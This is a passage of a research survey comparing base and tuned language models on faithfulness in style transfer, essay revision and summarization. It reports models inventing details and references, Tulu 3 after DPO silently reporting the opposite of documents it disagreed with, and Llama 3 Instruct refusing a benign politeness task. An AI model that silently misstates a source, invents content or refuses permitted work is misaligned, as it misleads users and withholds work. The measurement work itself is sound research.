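Changing a text's style usually means changing some of its words, so overlap tends to fall as style accuracy rises. Liu and Koehn produced this effect without further training. They gave one tuned model either the source itself or a version translated into another language and back, which removes some of the style. The translation step raised style accuracy and lowered reference overlap on all four datasets. On the medical texts, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 76.3% and overlap fell from 14.55 to 13.79. Two sets of outputs can therefore differ in this way even when they come from the same model.

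Mukherjee and colleagues' results for Llama 2 resemble those for LaMDA. With no examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter base model had 63.1% accuracy on English sentiment transfer and a source overlap of 42.0, while the chat version had 94.0% accuracy and an overlap of 38.4. The chat version's overlap may be slightly lower simply because it did the task more often, not because it embellished. The base model failed to produce the requested sentiment more than a third of the time, and any source it left nearly unchanged would have raised its overlap.

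One way around this is to compare overlap between outputs with about the same style accuracy. With no examples in the prompt, ChatGLM2, another model in Mukherjee and colleagues' tests, had 86.3% accuracy and a source overlap of 16.9. After they tuned it on 400 pairs of sentences, it had 86.8% accuracy and an overlap of 41.9. Since the accuracies are almost equal, the change of sentiment didn't require the prompted version's extra changes. Those changes could be rewording, addition or plain error, and a reader would have to check the claims to find out which.

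### Candidate selection and matched accuracy

The LaMDA results allow a rougher version of this comparison. LaMDA produced sixteen candidate rewrites for each source, choosing every next word from the 40 most probable. In an appendix, Reif and colleagues selected the candidate with the highest source overlap, then scored the selected rewrites for style accuracy and reference overlap. The changes in this table are relative to the results without selection:

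| Prompt | LaMDA version | Accuracy after selection (%) | Change | Reference overlap after selection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Before dialogue tuning | 31.4 | −38.3 | 61.5 | +32.9 |
| Zero-shot | After dialogue tuning | 46.8 | −12.3 | 24.2 | +6.6 |
| Five-shot | Before dialogue tuning | 61.5 | −21.7 | 55.6 | +35.8 |
| Five-shot | After dialogue tuning | 81.3 | −13.0 | 47.6 | +34.0 |
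| Augmented zero-shot | Before dialogue tuning | 65.0 | −14.6 | 49.3 | +33.2 |
| Augmented zero-shot | After dialogue tuning | 73.7 | −16.9 | 40.6 | +30.2 |

The five-shot results are the most informative. After selection, the tuned model had 81.3% accuracy and an overlap of 47.6. Without selection, the untuned model had 83.2% accuracy and an overlap of 19.8. So at nearly the same style accuracy, the tuned model's selected rewrites were much closer to the human ones. This suggests that dialogue tuning left LaMDA able to change a review's sentiment without changing most of its wording, since selection can only choose from rewrites the model produced.

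This suggests that tuning changed what LaMDA writes by default without removing its ability to stay close to a source. The default still matters because chatbot users normally get one rewrite, not the best of sixteen. If a model writes a close version one time in ten, the chance that at least one of sixteen independent attempts is close is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Selecting from sixteen attempts could then make the model look conservative even though nine out of ten users would get a freer rewrite.

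The whole 28-point gap also can't fairly be credited to the tuned model, because only its outputs went through selection. Selection raised the untuned model's overlap by 35.8 points, which is more than the gap itself. When both models' outputs go through selection, the untuned model again has more overlap, 55.6 against 47.6, but its style accuracy is about 20 points lower.

We can estimate a fairer comparison by supposing that Reif and colleagues had applied selection to a random 9% of the untuned model's five-shot outputs. Its accuracy would have fallen to the tuned model's 81.3%, and its overlap would have risen to about 23, still less than half of the tuned model's 47.6. (This is approximate, because BLEU does not average exactly across sentences.) By the same calculation, the tuned model has a smaller lead with the augmented prompt, about 41 to 30 at 73.7% accuracy. With the zero-shot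 prompt, the untuned model leads 48 to 24 at 46.8% accuracy. The tuned model's conversational replies to that prompt may explain why selection helped it so little. The tuned model reliably stayed close to the source only when the prompt included finished rewrites as examples.

Choosing candidates by source overlap alone also means always picking an unchanged copy if there is one. Accuracy fell to 31.4% for the untuned model's selected zero-shot outputs, so many of them were probably copies or near-copies. The tuned model's five-shot average of 47.6 could also come from a mixture of near-copies and free rewrites, as in the output of Krishna and colleagues' useless system. Only scores for individual sentences would show whether the rewrites with the right sentiment were also close to the source.

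Chance may also account for some of the differences, because the LaMDA comparison involves only one model of each kind. When Tikhonov and colleagues retrained the same systems from scratch, accuracy varied by up to 5 points and BLEU by up to 8. Their systems were small networks quite unlike LaMDA, so the same margins may not apply. The 6.2-point difference in five-shot overlap without selection is within the range they saw from retraining alone, but the matched-accuracy gap of about 25 points is well outside it.

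Other ways of selecting candidates would make the comparison fairer to both models. Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and Jurafsky (2022), in *Prompt-and-Rerank*, also generate several rewrites, but they choose the one with the highest product of three scores:

similarity to the source × strength of the requested style × fluency

BERTScore measures similarity by comparing a language model's representations of words, so it gives some credit for synonyms. For style, another model fills in the blank in "The following text is ___", followed by the rewrite, and the score is the probability it gives to the requested style. Fluency is the probability of the whole rewrite under GPT-2. An unchanged copy scores badly on style, so it is less likely to win.

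The fluency score penalizes long rewrites, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, and every additional word makes it smaller. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge this and also tried leaving the score out. In a study of added detail, keeping it would favour shorter candidates and might hide some of the additions the study was meant to detect. A simpler rule for LaMDA would have been to select, from each model's sixteen candidates, the one closest to the source among those the classifier put in the requested style.

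## Telling added detail from new wording

Overlap and style accuracy do not show whether the tuned LaMDA invented more detail than the untuned one. A reader can check by breaking each rewrite into claims and looking for each claim in the source. This is slow, and the result depends on rules the reader has to set beforehand. Several automatic measures can speed it up, but each misses some kinds of addition.

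### Checking a rewrite claim by claim

A claim here is the smallest part of a text that could be true or false on its own. The third rewrite of the bakery sentence makes four: the bakery is on Mill Street, it is a family business, it opens at seven, and its bread has usually sold out by noon. The check has four steps:

1. Split the rewrite into claims.
2. Compare each claim with the source, and record whether the source supports it (by stating or implying it), contradicts it or leaves it open.
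3. Among the claims that the source leaves open, mark those that the instruction asks for. These are requested additions.
4. Count the remaining open claims, which are the unsupported additions, for each rewrite and per 100 words of source.

The bakery rewrite has one unsupported addition. Its source has 16 words, so the rate is 100 × 1/16, or 6.25 per 100 source words. The count per rewrite measures how many additions a user can expect to see, but it tends to grow with the length of the source. The rate corrects for this by dividing by the source's length. Dividing by the rewrite's length instead would let padding lower the rate.

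Splitting a rewrite into claims takes some judgement. For example, "the late afternoon sun" could be one claim or two. These choices matter little when comparing two models, as long as the same person splits both sets of rewrites by the same rule and doesn't know which model wrote each one.

When the task is to change the sentiment, checking the rewrite takes one more step, because the rewrite is supposed to contradict the source. For the complaint about Joe's, the reader would first write down the reversed claim, that the place has got better and better since it changed hands, and then check the rewrite against that.

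### The old man in the brown coat

In *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models*, the "more descriptive" rewrite of the text about the old man in the street shows how important the third step is. LaMDA expanded the source from 16 words to 29.

A reasonable rule for this instruction is that the model may describe the people and things already in the scene, along with the weather and the light, but may not add objects or events. The claims then sort as follows:

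| Claim in the rewrite | What the source says | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The man has a brown coat | The same | Supported |
| It is a trench coat | Nothing | Requested addition |
| The coat has snow on it | Nothing | Requested addition |
| It is late afternoon | Nothing | Requested addition |
| The sun is out | Nothing | Requested addition |
| The man casts a long shadow across the road | Nothing | Requested addition |
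| There is a telephone booth | Nothing | Unsupported addition |
| The man is leaning against the booth | He is standing in the middle of the street | Contradiction |

By this rule, the rewrite contains one unsupported addition, or 6.25 per 100 source words. A looser rule that allowed new scenery would reduce the count to zero. If the instruction had only been to paraphrase, all six additions would count, for a rate of 37.5. The contradiction remains under every rule. The rewrite also leaves out that he is old and that his coat is weatherbeaten, but omissions should be counted separately.

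Another instruction was to include the word "park", and LaMDA moved the man from the middle of the street to the middle of Central Park. The instruction accounts for the park, but LaMDA didn't need to choose Central Park or remove the street to follow it.

### Instructions to raters

Reif and colleagues told their raters that extra information was acceptable if the people, events and objects in the sentence stayed the same. They also told raters not to penalize changes of meaning that the requested style required. In one example from the instructions, the source is "I love this store" and the requested style is angrier. A rewrite that calls the store horrible and adds that the shopping "took forever", which the source doesn't mention, earns 100 out of 100 for meaning, the same as "I adore the store." A rater following these instructions would have no reason to penalize "a family business"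 in the bakery sentence.

The augmented prompt also included an example of invented detail. The source text for one of its finished rewrites contains only the fact that it was dark when a man called Mohammed left the theatre. The rewrite, which is supposed to be more about the movie, adds that the film was longer than he expected, had excellent ratings and disappointed him a little. LaMDA received this example both before and after dialogue tuning.

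Shu and colleagues gave their raters a stricter definition, under which a rewrite was factual if it provided only the information in the source, "without adding anything". But on their scale of 0 to 2, a rewrite could still score 2 if its additions or contradictions were unimportant, or if it was hard to say whether they were true. Five language experts used this scale to rate 80 examples. Human rewrites averaged 1.985, and the averages for the five models ranged from 1.927 to 1.99. Nearly every rewrite scored at the top of the scale, so these ratings are of little use for comparing how much the models embellish.

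### Automatic aids

Several measures can help a reader find suspicious rewrites or compare large numbers of them:

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Length ratio (words in the rewrite divided by words in the source) | Long additions and padding | Additions in a rewrite that also cuts or condenses |
| New names and numbers | Invented references, changed times and places | Additions in ordinary words, such as "a family business" |
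| Edit distance (words inserted, deleted or replaced) | How much of the wording changed | Whether the new words make new claims |
| Embedding distance | A general movement in meaning | Which claim changed, and small but serious changes |
| Entailment from source to rewrite | Additions and contradictions | Omissions, and some additions in long passages |
| Entailment from rewrite to source | Omissions and contradictions | Additions |

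The Central Park rewrite has the same number of words as its source, so its length ratio is 1. Only two words differ, so its edit ratio (edit distance divided by source length) is 2/16, or about 0.13. The faithful rewrite of the bakery sentence adds no detail, yet its edit ratio is 9/16, or about 0.56. A check for new names would catch Central Park but miss the additions in the more descriptive rewrite, which are all common nouns.

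An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Embedding distance measures how far apart the lists for the source and the rewrite are, which gives some idea of how much the meaning changed. But a single number for a whole essay can't show whether the rewrite added, removed or reversed a claim.

Entailment comes closest to the claim-by-claim check, especially when scored in both directions. Adding "a family business" should lower only the source-to-rewrite score, because the rewrite still entails everything in the source. Leaving out the second half of the sentence, about the bread, should lower only the rewrite-to-source score. "Nine o'clock" should lower both scores because it contradicts the source. A rewrite that adds one detail and drops another should also lower both, so two low scores don't necessarily mean a contradiction.

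This test doesn't suit LaMDA's restaurant reviews as it stands, because a rewrite that successfully changes the sentiment should fail it in both directions. Comparing against a human rewrite instead of the source would avoid the problem, since the human rewrite already has the requested sentiment.

### What OpenRewriteEval measures

Shu and colleagues combined several of these measures in OpenRewriteEval, a benchmark of 1,629 source texts, each paired with an instruction and a human rewrite. They also used the measures to train models, so the benchmark shows the strengths and limits of entailment.

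The researchers collected 24,384 examples for supervised tuning: 18,196 from Wikipedia edits and 6,188 with instructions and rewrites produced by language models. An entailment classifier checked the examples in both directions. If an example failed, the researchers removed the unsupported material from the rewrite when a simple rule could do so, and otherwise discarded the example. They also discarded rewrites that barely differed from their sources.

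For reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled rewrites from the model before and after supervised tuning and used rules to label each one good or bad. A good rewrite had to score at least 0.7 for entailment in each direction and differ enough from its source. (The paper gives the minimum edit ratio as 1.2, which may be a misprint, because the benchmark's human rewrites average 0.71.) A shortened text had to keep at least 60% of its source's length, and an elaborated text had to be at least twice as long as its source. They then used pairs of good and bad rewrites to adjust a reward model already trained on general preference data.

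The table compares their models with ChatGPT, in its GPT-3.5 version, and with the human rewrites:

| Rewrites | Edit ratio | Entailment, source to rewrite | Entailment, rewrite to source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, all tasks | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Human, changed formality | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Human, elaborated | 1.34 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| PaLM 2, untuned | 1.22 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 after supervised tuning | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
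| The same, after RL with the general reward model | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| The same, after RL with the adjusted reward model | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| ChatGPT | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Many of the untuned model's outputs were probably failed attempts at the task rather than rewrites with extra detail. Its score of 0.63 looks like heavy embellishment, but it scored only 0.37 in the other direction, so its outputs had also lost much of the source.

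ChatGPT's rewrites were as well supported by the source as the human rewrites, but they changed far less of the text. Raters also scored ChatGPT lower for following the instruction, at 1.478 out of 2 against 1.833 for people. A model can get a high entailment score by changing little, so that score should be read alongside an edit ratio or a style score.

Support from the source barely changed after reinforcement learning with the general reward model, going from 0.93 to 0.94. This is one of the few measurements of how general preference training affects rewriting, and it shows no increase in unsupported content. But the paper doesn't describe what the general preference data rewarded, so that data may have had nothing to do with being engaging.

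The classifier may also miss many additions. The people who wrote the elaborations were told to add relevant information and ideas without making up facts, and they roughly doubled the length of the texts. Much of what they added cannot have followed from the source. Yet the elaborations scored 0.92 for support, higher than the 0.87 for changes of formality, which were only slightly longer than their sources. If the classifier caught every addition, the elaborations should have scored much lower. It may miss new claims in long passages, or score them as supported when they are plausible. Giving it one claim at a time would probably help, and a person could then check the claims with low scores.

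### Student essays revised by three models

Abdulhai and colleagues applied other measures to longer texts. They used essays on self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised after receiving an expert's comments. They gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five kinds of instruction: general revision, minimal edits, grammar correction, completion and expansion. They compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

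With the general instruction, the models changed the essays much more than the students did:

| Measure | Students | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence in word frequencies | About 0.2 to 0.3 | Average of 0.476 for Claude Haiku, above 0.7 for many GPT-5 mini essays |
| Adjectives | Usually less than 5% change | Up 57% to 90% |
| Pronouns | Usually less than 5% change | Down 40% to 60% |
| Positive words | Usually less than 5% change | Up 37% to 54% |
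| Negative words | Usually less than 5% change | Up 24% to 38% |

The divergence is zero when two texts use the same words equally often. None of these measures separates new claims from new wording. Extra adjectives may describe things the student never mentioned, or may only replace a plainer phrase.

Abdulhai and colleagues also used embeddings and found that the models moved the essays farther than the students did, and mostly in one direction. They stress that this happened even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. But the size of the shift depended heavily on whether the models were given the expert's comments. Without the comments, the shifts for grammar edits were 0.010 for Claude Haiku, 0.012 for Gemini and 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. With them, the shifts were about three times as large for Gemini (0.033) and GPT-5 mini (0.042).

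The paper describes its "minimal" edits as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt asked the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. On a second embedding model, whose scale differs from the first, minimal edits without comments produced shifts of 0.347 for Gemini and 0.240 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.039 and 0.051 for grammar edits. Most of the shift in the minimal condition therefore probably came from following the prompt.

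Reading the essays shows more than the distances do. One student began with a car crash in which a group of friends swerved into a tree on a windy, slippery road while on their way to a birthday celebration. The student was waiting for them and didn't say what caused the crash. The essay goes on to mention tiredness, distraction and alcohol, but as things that affect drivers in general. GPT-5 mini revised this essay in all five ways:

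| Instruction | What GPT-5 mini added about the crash |
|---|---|
| Correct the grammar | Nothing |
| Rewrite at a similar length | It has haunted the writer |
| Revise the essay | The road was icy, and impaired judgement and a lapse of attention helped cause the crash |
| Complete the essay | It was preventable, and tiredness, road conditions and possibly alcohol combined to cause it |
| Expand the ideas | The writer remembers the trip as ordinary, with people laughing, distracted and in a rush |

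In the last version, the student remembers a journey they did not take. An instruction to expand the ideas with more detail allows further arguments about road safety, but hardly a made-up memory. The invented causes are just as serious, since they blame real people for their own injuries.

Grammar edits were not always so restrained. Another student wrote about 400 words against self-driving cars. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit makes at least seven claims that the draft doesn't support:

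- Hackers could disable safety features.
- The results could be worse than those of typical human mistakes.
- Human drivers make split-second decisions from complex cues.
- Current AI struggles to interpret those cues in every situation.
- The need for training undermines the promised convenience.
- Employers would face extra costs.
- Testing should continue, with caution and regulation.

The seven unsupported additions amount to about 1.8 per 100 source words, though none were requested. The last claim also softens the student's conclusion that the effort would be better spent on ordinary cars and educating drivers. The edit contains no new names or numbers, so a check for those would have missed all seven additions.

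The students' revisions are a poor standard for faithfulness, because students are free to add claims to their own essays. The student who described the crash added paragraphs about lost jobs and inattentive passengers. These revisions show what the students wanted to say after reading the comments, but a model that made the same changes without being asked would have added several unsupported claims.

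Deleting or reframing text can also change its meaning. One student listed several objections to self-driving cars before deciding in their favour. GPT-5 mini's general revision reduced the objections to a remark that the technology was imperfect. Claude Haiku's reversal of the drawbacks and benefits, described earlier, changed an argument without adding much to it. An embedding distance reflects these changes as well as invented details.

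Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be partly responsible. Training on many people's ratings could favour text that most readers find convincing, which might explain why the revised essays became both more emotional and more analytical. This is a reasonable guess, but all three models had been trained this way, and the study included no untuned versions for comparison.

### Invented references in shorter texts

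*CLEAR*, which used the same collection of student essays along with other arguments, found nearly the opposite, that models made the texts more focused without changing what they meant. The results disagree partly because none of *CLEAR*'s automatic measures of meaning compares the claims in a rewrite with those in the source. They cover sentiment, the general quality of the text and the depth of its rhetorical structure.

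The researchers found the invented references only when they read a sample of Llama 3.1's rewrites. They don't report how many they found, so the finding shows that such additions happen but not how often. Citing a study that doesn't exist is a serious error in an argument because it makes a claim look better supported than it is.

Measuring length would not have helped find the added details. On average, the models shortened the texts in the collections of longer texts by about 5% to 37%, and lengthened only the very short arguments, by about 40%. Comparing whole sentences would also have missed many additions. When rewriting the students' first drafts, Llama 3.1 merged sentences 5.5 times per essay on average, but added a new sentence only about once in every two essays.

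A model can add new detail when it merges sentences. *CLEAR* reports that Llama 3.1 used many more appositions, which are phrases that rename or describe the noun beside them, as in "the hippocampus, a brain region critical for learning and memory". Some of these appositions may only restate details from elsewhere in the essay, so a reader would have to check each one against the source to tell whether it added anything.

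## Comparing models before and after tuning

Llama 3.1 invented references when it improved people's arguments, but we can't attribute this to its conversational training without knowing how often the untuned base model does the same. Several developers release both versions of their models, so researchers can give the same text to a base model and to the version tuned from it. LaMDA was one such pair. Most of the pairs below date from 2022 to 2024, so their scores are not a guide to current models, but they help show whether tuning shifts different models' scores in the same direction.

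### What the two versions share

Models from different families differ in size, architecture and pretraining data, and any of these can matter more than tuning. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025), Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters wrote unfaithful summaries 64% to 83% of the time, depending on the dataset. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did so 17% to 30% of the time.

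A base model and its tuned version have the same size, architecture and pretraining, so comparing them is the most informative option for anyone who can't train a model. Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 15 tasks in *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* and found that the results depended more on a model's family than on whether it was base or tuned.

### What still differs

Tuning often combines several kinds of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the training of the Instruct version of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers first tuned the base model on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by other models, then on about 2.2 million examples, some of which taught it to call software functions. They then trained it on 260,000 preference pairs and finished with reinforcement learning. If the Instruct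 version adds more detail than the base model, any of these stages could be the reason. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) warns that comparisons between public versions "do not isolate the effect of an individual training objective".

The tuned version is also better at following its prompt. In the same paper, OLMo 2 failed to recall information from its prompt 194 times out of 400 before tuning and 58 times after supervised tuning. A model that can't recall its prompt can't reliably reproduce a source, so tuning may remove errors from rewrites without affecting any tendency to embellish. But according to *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024), tuning can also teach a model to rely less on the user's text, when the training examples can be answered without it.

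Finally, the two versions usually receive different prompts, and a chatbot's prompt often begins with general instructions called a system prompt. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025), GPT-3.5 was given either a short system prompt or the long one used for ChatGPT, then continued English texts. With the long prompt, its style was closer to GPT-4's than to its own with the short prompt. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models rewrote personal stories, and their average effect on 13 features of style was 32% smaller when the prompt asked them to preserve the writer's voice.

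### Llama and BLOOM on style transfer

Mukherjee and colleagues tested base and tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and BLOOM. Llama 2's Chat version had supervised tuning and RLHF. BLOOMz, the tuned version of BLOOM, learned from a large mixture of language tasks rather than from conversation. The prompts asked for a change of sentiment and told the models to keep the other content the same. In the results for English, content similarity compares embeddings of the rewrite and the source, and each cell gives the base model's score followed by the tuned version's:

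| Pair | Examples in prompt | Style accuracy (%) | Content similarity | Overlap (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and Chat | None | 63.1 → 94.0 | 75.5 → 78.0 | 42.0 → 38.4 |
| Llama 2 13B and Chat | None | 69.7 → 92.2 | 77.4 → 77.2 | 45.2 → 39.6 |
| Llama 3 8B and Instruct | None | 76.9 → 92.2 | 80.4 → 69.3 | 45.9 → 35.0 |
| BLOOM 7B and BLOOMz | None | 37.8 → 26.0 | 77.4 → 40.3 | 39.8 → about 12.6 |
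| Llama 2 7B and Chat | Four | 54.9 → 92.1 | 32.2 → 74.5 | 3.0 → 36.2 |
| Llama 3 8B and Instruct | Four | 67.9 → about 52.3 | 43.3 → 11.1 | 12.5 → 1.4 |
| BLOOM 7B and BLOOMz | Four | 32.1 → 35.2 | 78.8 → 74.3 | 43.5 → 39.3 |

(The figures marked "about" follow from the averages in the paper.)

Without examples in the prompt, all three Llama pairs show the same pattern as LaMDA, with higher accuracy and lower overlap after tuning. Overlap also fell for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 in Hindi and Bengali. But content similarity hardly changed for the two Llama 2 pairs, which suggests that overlap fell because of new wording more than new content. Llama 3 is more likely to have added detail, since its similarity fell by 11 points, though losing content would also lower similarity.

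BLOOMz doesn't fit the pattern, because its accuracy fell too. With examples in the prompt, the Llama 2 result reverses, and the Chat version has 33 points more overlap than the base model. This is odd because LaMDA showed the pattern only when its prompt contained examples.

Most of the reversal comes from the base model's scores. Mukherjee and colleagues averaged the results for making reviews positive and making them negative, so a system that returned the same positive sentence every time would score about 50% for accuracy. Accuracy near 50% with almost no overlap with the source suggests that the output had little to do with it. Llama 2's base model with examples scored close to this, with 54.9% accuracy and an overlap of 3.0, as did Llama 3's Instruct version, so neither result is evidence about embellishment.

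The overlap scores also need some caution, because Mukherjee and colleagues describe them as overlap with the source text, but some look more like overlap with human rewrites (reference overlap). When Llama 7B, an older base model, rewrote Bengali reviews, its accuracy was 12.0%. Unchanged copies would score about the same, because the Bengali classifier was wrong 12.2% of the time. Copies should have a source overlap of 100, but Llama's was 30.9, and two OPT base models with similar accuracy scored 30.0 and 30.3. Either all three models reworded the reviews to about the same degree without changing the sentiment, or their outputs were compared with human rewrites. The direction of each pair's result is the same either way.

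Capital letters may account for some of the lost overlap. The source texts are in lower case, while Llama 2's Chat version writes "Also, Matt" where the source has "also matt". Unless the program ignores capitals, capitalizing just the first two words of "also matt wasn't that cool and not that helpful" lowers its source overlap from 100 to about 73, leaving punctuation aside.

As with ChatGLM2, it is fairer to compare overlap at similar accuracy. Llama 2 13B tuned on the same 400 sentence pairs had an accuracy of 92.0% and an overlap of 47.3, while the Chat version without examples had 92.2% and 39.6. For Llama 3, accuracy was again about 92% for both versions, and overlap was 46.8 for the model tuned on sentence pairs and 35.0 for Instruct. So the general-purpose versions changed more than the task required. However, the sentence pairs also taught the tuned models to edit lightly, as that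 dataset does, so the gap can't be attributed to conversational training alone.

Human raters gave the 7B Chat version of Llama 2 a score of 4.86 out of 5 for preserving content in 50 English outputs. They didn't rate its base model, and they were asked to judge how much of the original meaning survived, so an added detail wouldn't necessarily lower the score. The Chat version's two published English outputs add nothing. One changes half of a complaint about someone named Matt, making him "very helpful" but still not that cool. The other was supposed to make "thank you amanda, i will be back!" negative but only removed the thanks.

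### Copied sources and ignored instructions

A weak base model can make tuning look harmful or helpful, depending on how the base model fails. Suppose a base model and its tuned version each add one unsupported detail in every five genuine rewrites, and both receive 100 sources. The tuned version rewrites them all and adds 20 unsupported details.

Suppose a base model and its tuned version both make one addition per five rewrites, and the tuned version rewrites all 100 source reviews, making 20 additions. If the base model copies 40 reviews unchanged and rewrites the other 60, it makes 12 additions, and tuning appears to have raised the number by two thirds. If it instead rewrites 70 reviews and continues the other 30 with two new claims each, it makes 14 + 60 = 74 additions, and tuning appears to have removed almost three quarters of them. To compare the models fairly, researchers need to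 report copies and ignored instructions separately, and compare additions only on sources that both models rewrote.

Both problems probably affect the Llama 2 results. When Mukherjee and colleagues asked the models to make toxic English sentences polite, the classifier accepted only 20.6% of the 7B base model's outputs, compared with 82.8% of the Chat version's. The base model's overlap was higher, 37.5 against 25.9, but it left most of the sentences toxic. (Llama 3's Instruct version refused the task.) With examples in the sentiment prompt, the base model instead produced text unrelated to the input, which made the Chat version look very faithful by comparison.

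*Implementing Long Text Style Transfer with LLMs* (2025) reports that prompted models tend to restyle the first paragraphs of a long text and barely change the rest.

### Summarization

Summaries give only indirect evidence about rewriting, because a summarizer has to leave material out. In *Zero-shot Conversational Summarization Evaluations with small Large Language Models*, Manuvinakurike, Sahay and colleagues (2023) compared two base models, Llama and Falcon, with versions tuned to follow instructions, Alpaca and Falcon Instruct. The tuned models' summaries contained fewer new word sequences, which the researchers attribute to fewer hallucinations.

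But the score for new sequences divides their number by the length of the conversation, not the summary, so shorter summaries get lower scores. These are the results for SAMSum, a collection of chats, with length and new sequences as percentages of the conversation's length:

| Model | Summary length | New two-word sequences | New sequences divided by summary length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 56.6 | 85.7 | 1.51 |
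| Alpaca | 35.2 | 52.8 | 1.50 |
| Falcon 7B | 58.8 | 89.7 | 1.53 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 34.0 | 52.6 | 1.55 |
| MPT 7B | 58.3 | 83.0 | 1.42 |
| MPT 7B Chat | 63.6 | 92.3 | 1.45 |

Alpaca's summaries had 38% fewer new sequences than Llama's and were 38% shorter. Tuning Falcon reduced new sequences by 41% and length by 42%. Relative to length, tuning made almost no difference in these two pairs. In the MPT pair, reported in an appendix, the tuned model's summaries were slightly longer and had more new sequences. Exactly what the score counts is also unclear, because the printed formula describes sequences that the summary shares with the conversation. A new sequence may also be only a paraphrase.

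The *Hallucinations Leaderboard* has a broader faithfulness score, on which higher is better:

| Base model | Base score | Tuned version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.94 | Chat | +0.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 37.94 | Vicuna | −0.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39.75 | Chat | +2.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.62 | Instruct | +4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.62 | OpenHermes | +5.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.62 | Zephyr | −2.5 |
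| Falcon 7B | 32.81 | Instruct | +0.8 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves faithfulness, and it did in five of the seven cases. The two exceptions come from the same model families as some of the models that improved, so the kind of tuning seems to matter at least as much as the family. Both exceptions are chatbots, but so are the Llama 2 Chat models, which improved.

Zephyr is the more interesting exception. According to *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), its developers tuned Mistral 7B on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, and then applied DPO. In Mukherjee and colleagues' tests, Zephyr also kept less of the original wording than Mistral's Instruct version. Its overlap scores were 23.1 against 29.3 for sentiment and 13.2 against 33.1 for removing toxicity. But its content similarity for sentiment was higher, at 71.4 against 65.8, so we can't conclude that it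 invented more.

The leaderboard score is a poor measure of added detail. It averages results for summarization, reading comprehension, following instructions and detecting other models' hallucinations. Even the summarization part measures word overlap with a reference summary. Since following instructions counts as faithfulness, a tuned model can score higher without becoming less likely to embellish.

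### Style without a source to follow

In *LMStyle Benchmark*, Chen (2024) asked models to reply to a line of dialogue in a given style. Falcon's Instruct version produced the requested sentiment 87.9% of the time, against 81.7% for its base model. But when ChatGPT graded how appropriate the replies were, from 0 to 100, the Instruct version scored 50.9 and the base model 73.6. Not every tuned model showed this decline. Vicuna's average grade was almost the same as that of its base model, LLaMA 7B. ChatGPT's grades also correlated only weakly with human judgements, at about 0.23. More importantly, neither the sentiment score nor the appropriateness grade measures faithfulness to a source, because a chatbot's reply is supposed to contain new content.

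The benchmark by Milička and colleagues also measures only style. They gave models the first 500 words of English texts and compared the continuations with the human writers' own on six dimensions of style, such as how narrative a text is. The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts overall, and its tuned version did worse. However, only the tuned models had a system prompt.

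Most models in the benchmark moved away from an involved, interactive style toward an informational one, which is not what we would expect if training had made their prose more conversational. In one sample, GPT-4.5 continued a memoir with many more descriptive adjectives than the human writer used. This looks more like embellishment, but GPT-4.5 had been asked to continue the text, so adding new details was part of the task.

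### Comparing each stage of training

Some developers now release a copy of their model after each stage of training, which helps to show when a change occurred. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) used these copies to study summaries by OLMo 3 and another open model, Tulu 3. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their main claim. One version made a claim that models accept as true, and the other made a claim that they reject. Some of the rejected claims were health misinformation or social prejudice. A faithful summary reports either kind of claim as written.

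The researchers measured how much less often a model was faithful when it disagreed with the claim. This gap was small after supervised tuning and grew with DPO:

| Model | Gap after supervised tuning (points) | Gap after DPO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

Tulu 3 70B summarized documents with unsafe or prejudiced claims faithfully 90.9% of the time before DPO and 36.3% after. In 46.9% of cases, the model reported the opposite of what the document said without telling the reader. Zahraei and colleagues distinguish these contradictions from invented content. A few other errors do add content, such as calling a claim "debunked" when the source doesn't.

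For OLMo 3, they also included the base model. To avoid the problem of ignored instructions, they had each version score faithful and unfaithful summaries written by the final model, and measured how often it scored the faithful one higher. The final model preferred faithful summaries more often than the base model did on factual, mathematical and subjective content, but less often on safety content, where the largest drop came at DPO. Because the unfaithful summaries were the final model's own mistakes, this method may be a little unfair to that model, which makes its improvement on the other content more convincing.

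In an additional experiment, Zahraei and colleagues traced part of the effect to safety examples in the training data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with and without these examples, keeping the rest of the process the same. When they left the examples out, the gap on safety documents after DPO was 7.5 points smaller, but faithfulness on factual and mathematical documents was slightly worse. Comparing only the public versions could not have separated these two effects.

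### How far the results agree

In style transfer without examples, the differences between tuned and base models are fairly consistent. The tuned Llama models changed the sentiment more reliably than their base models and shared less wording with the comparison texts, as LaMDA did with some prompts. The lower overlap could come from embellishment, but also from freer wording or from base models leaving too much unchanged. With examples in the prompt, the direction of the difference depends on which model failed at the task.

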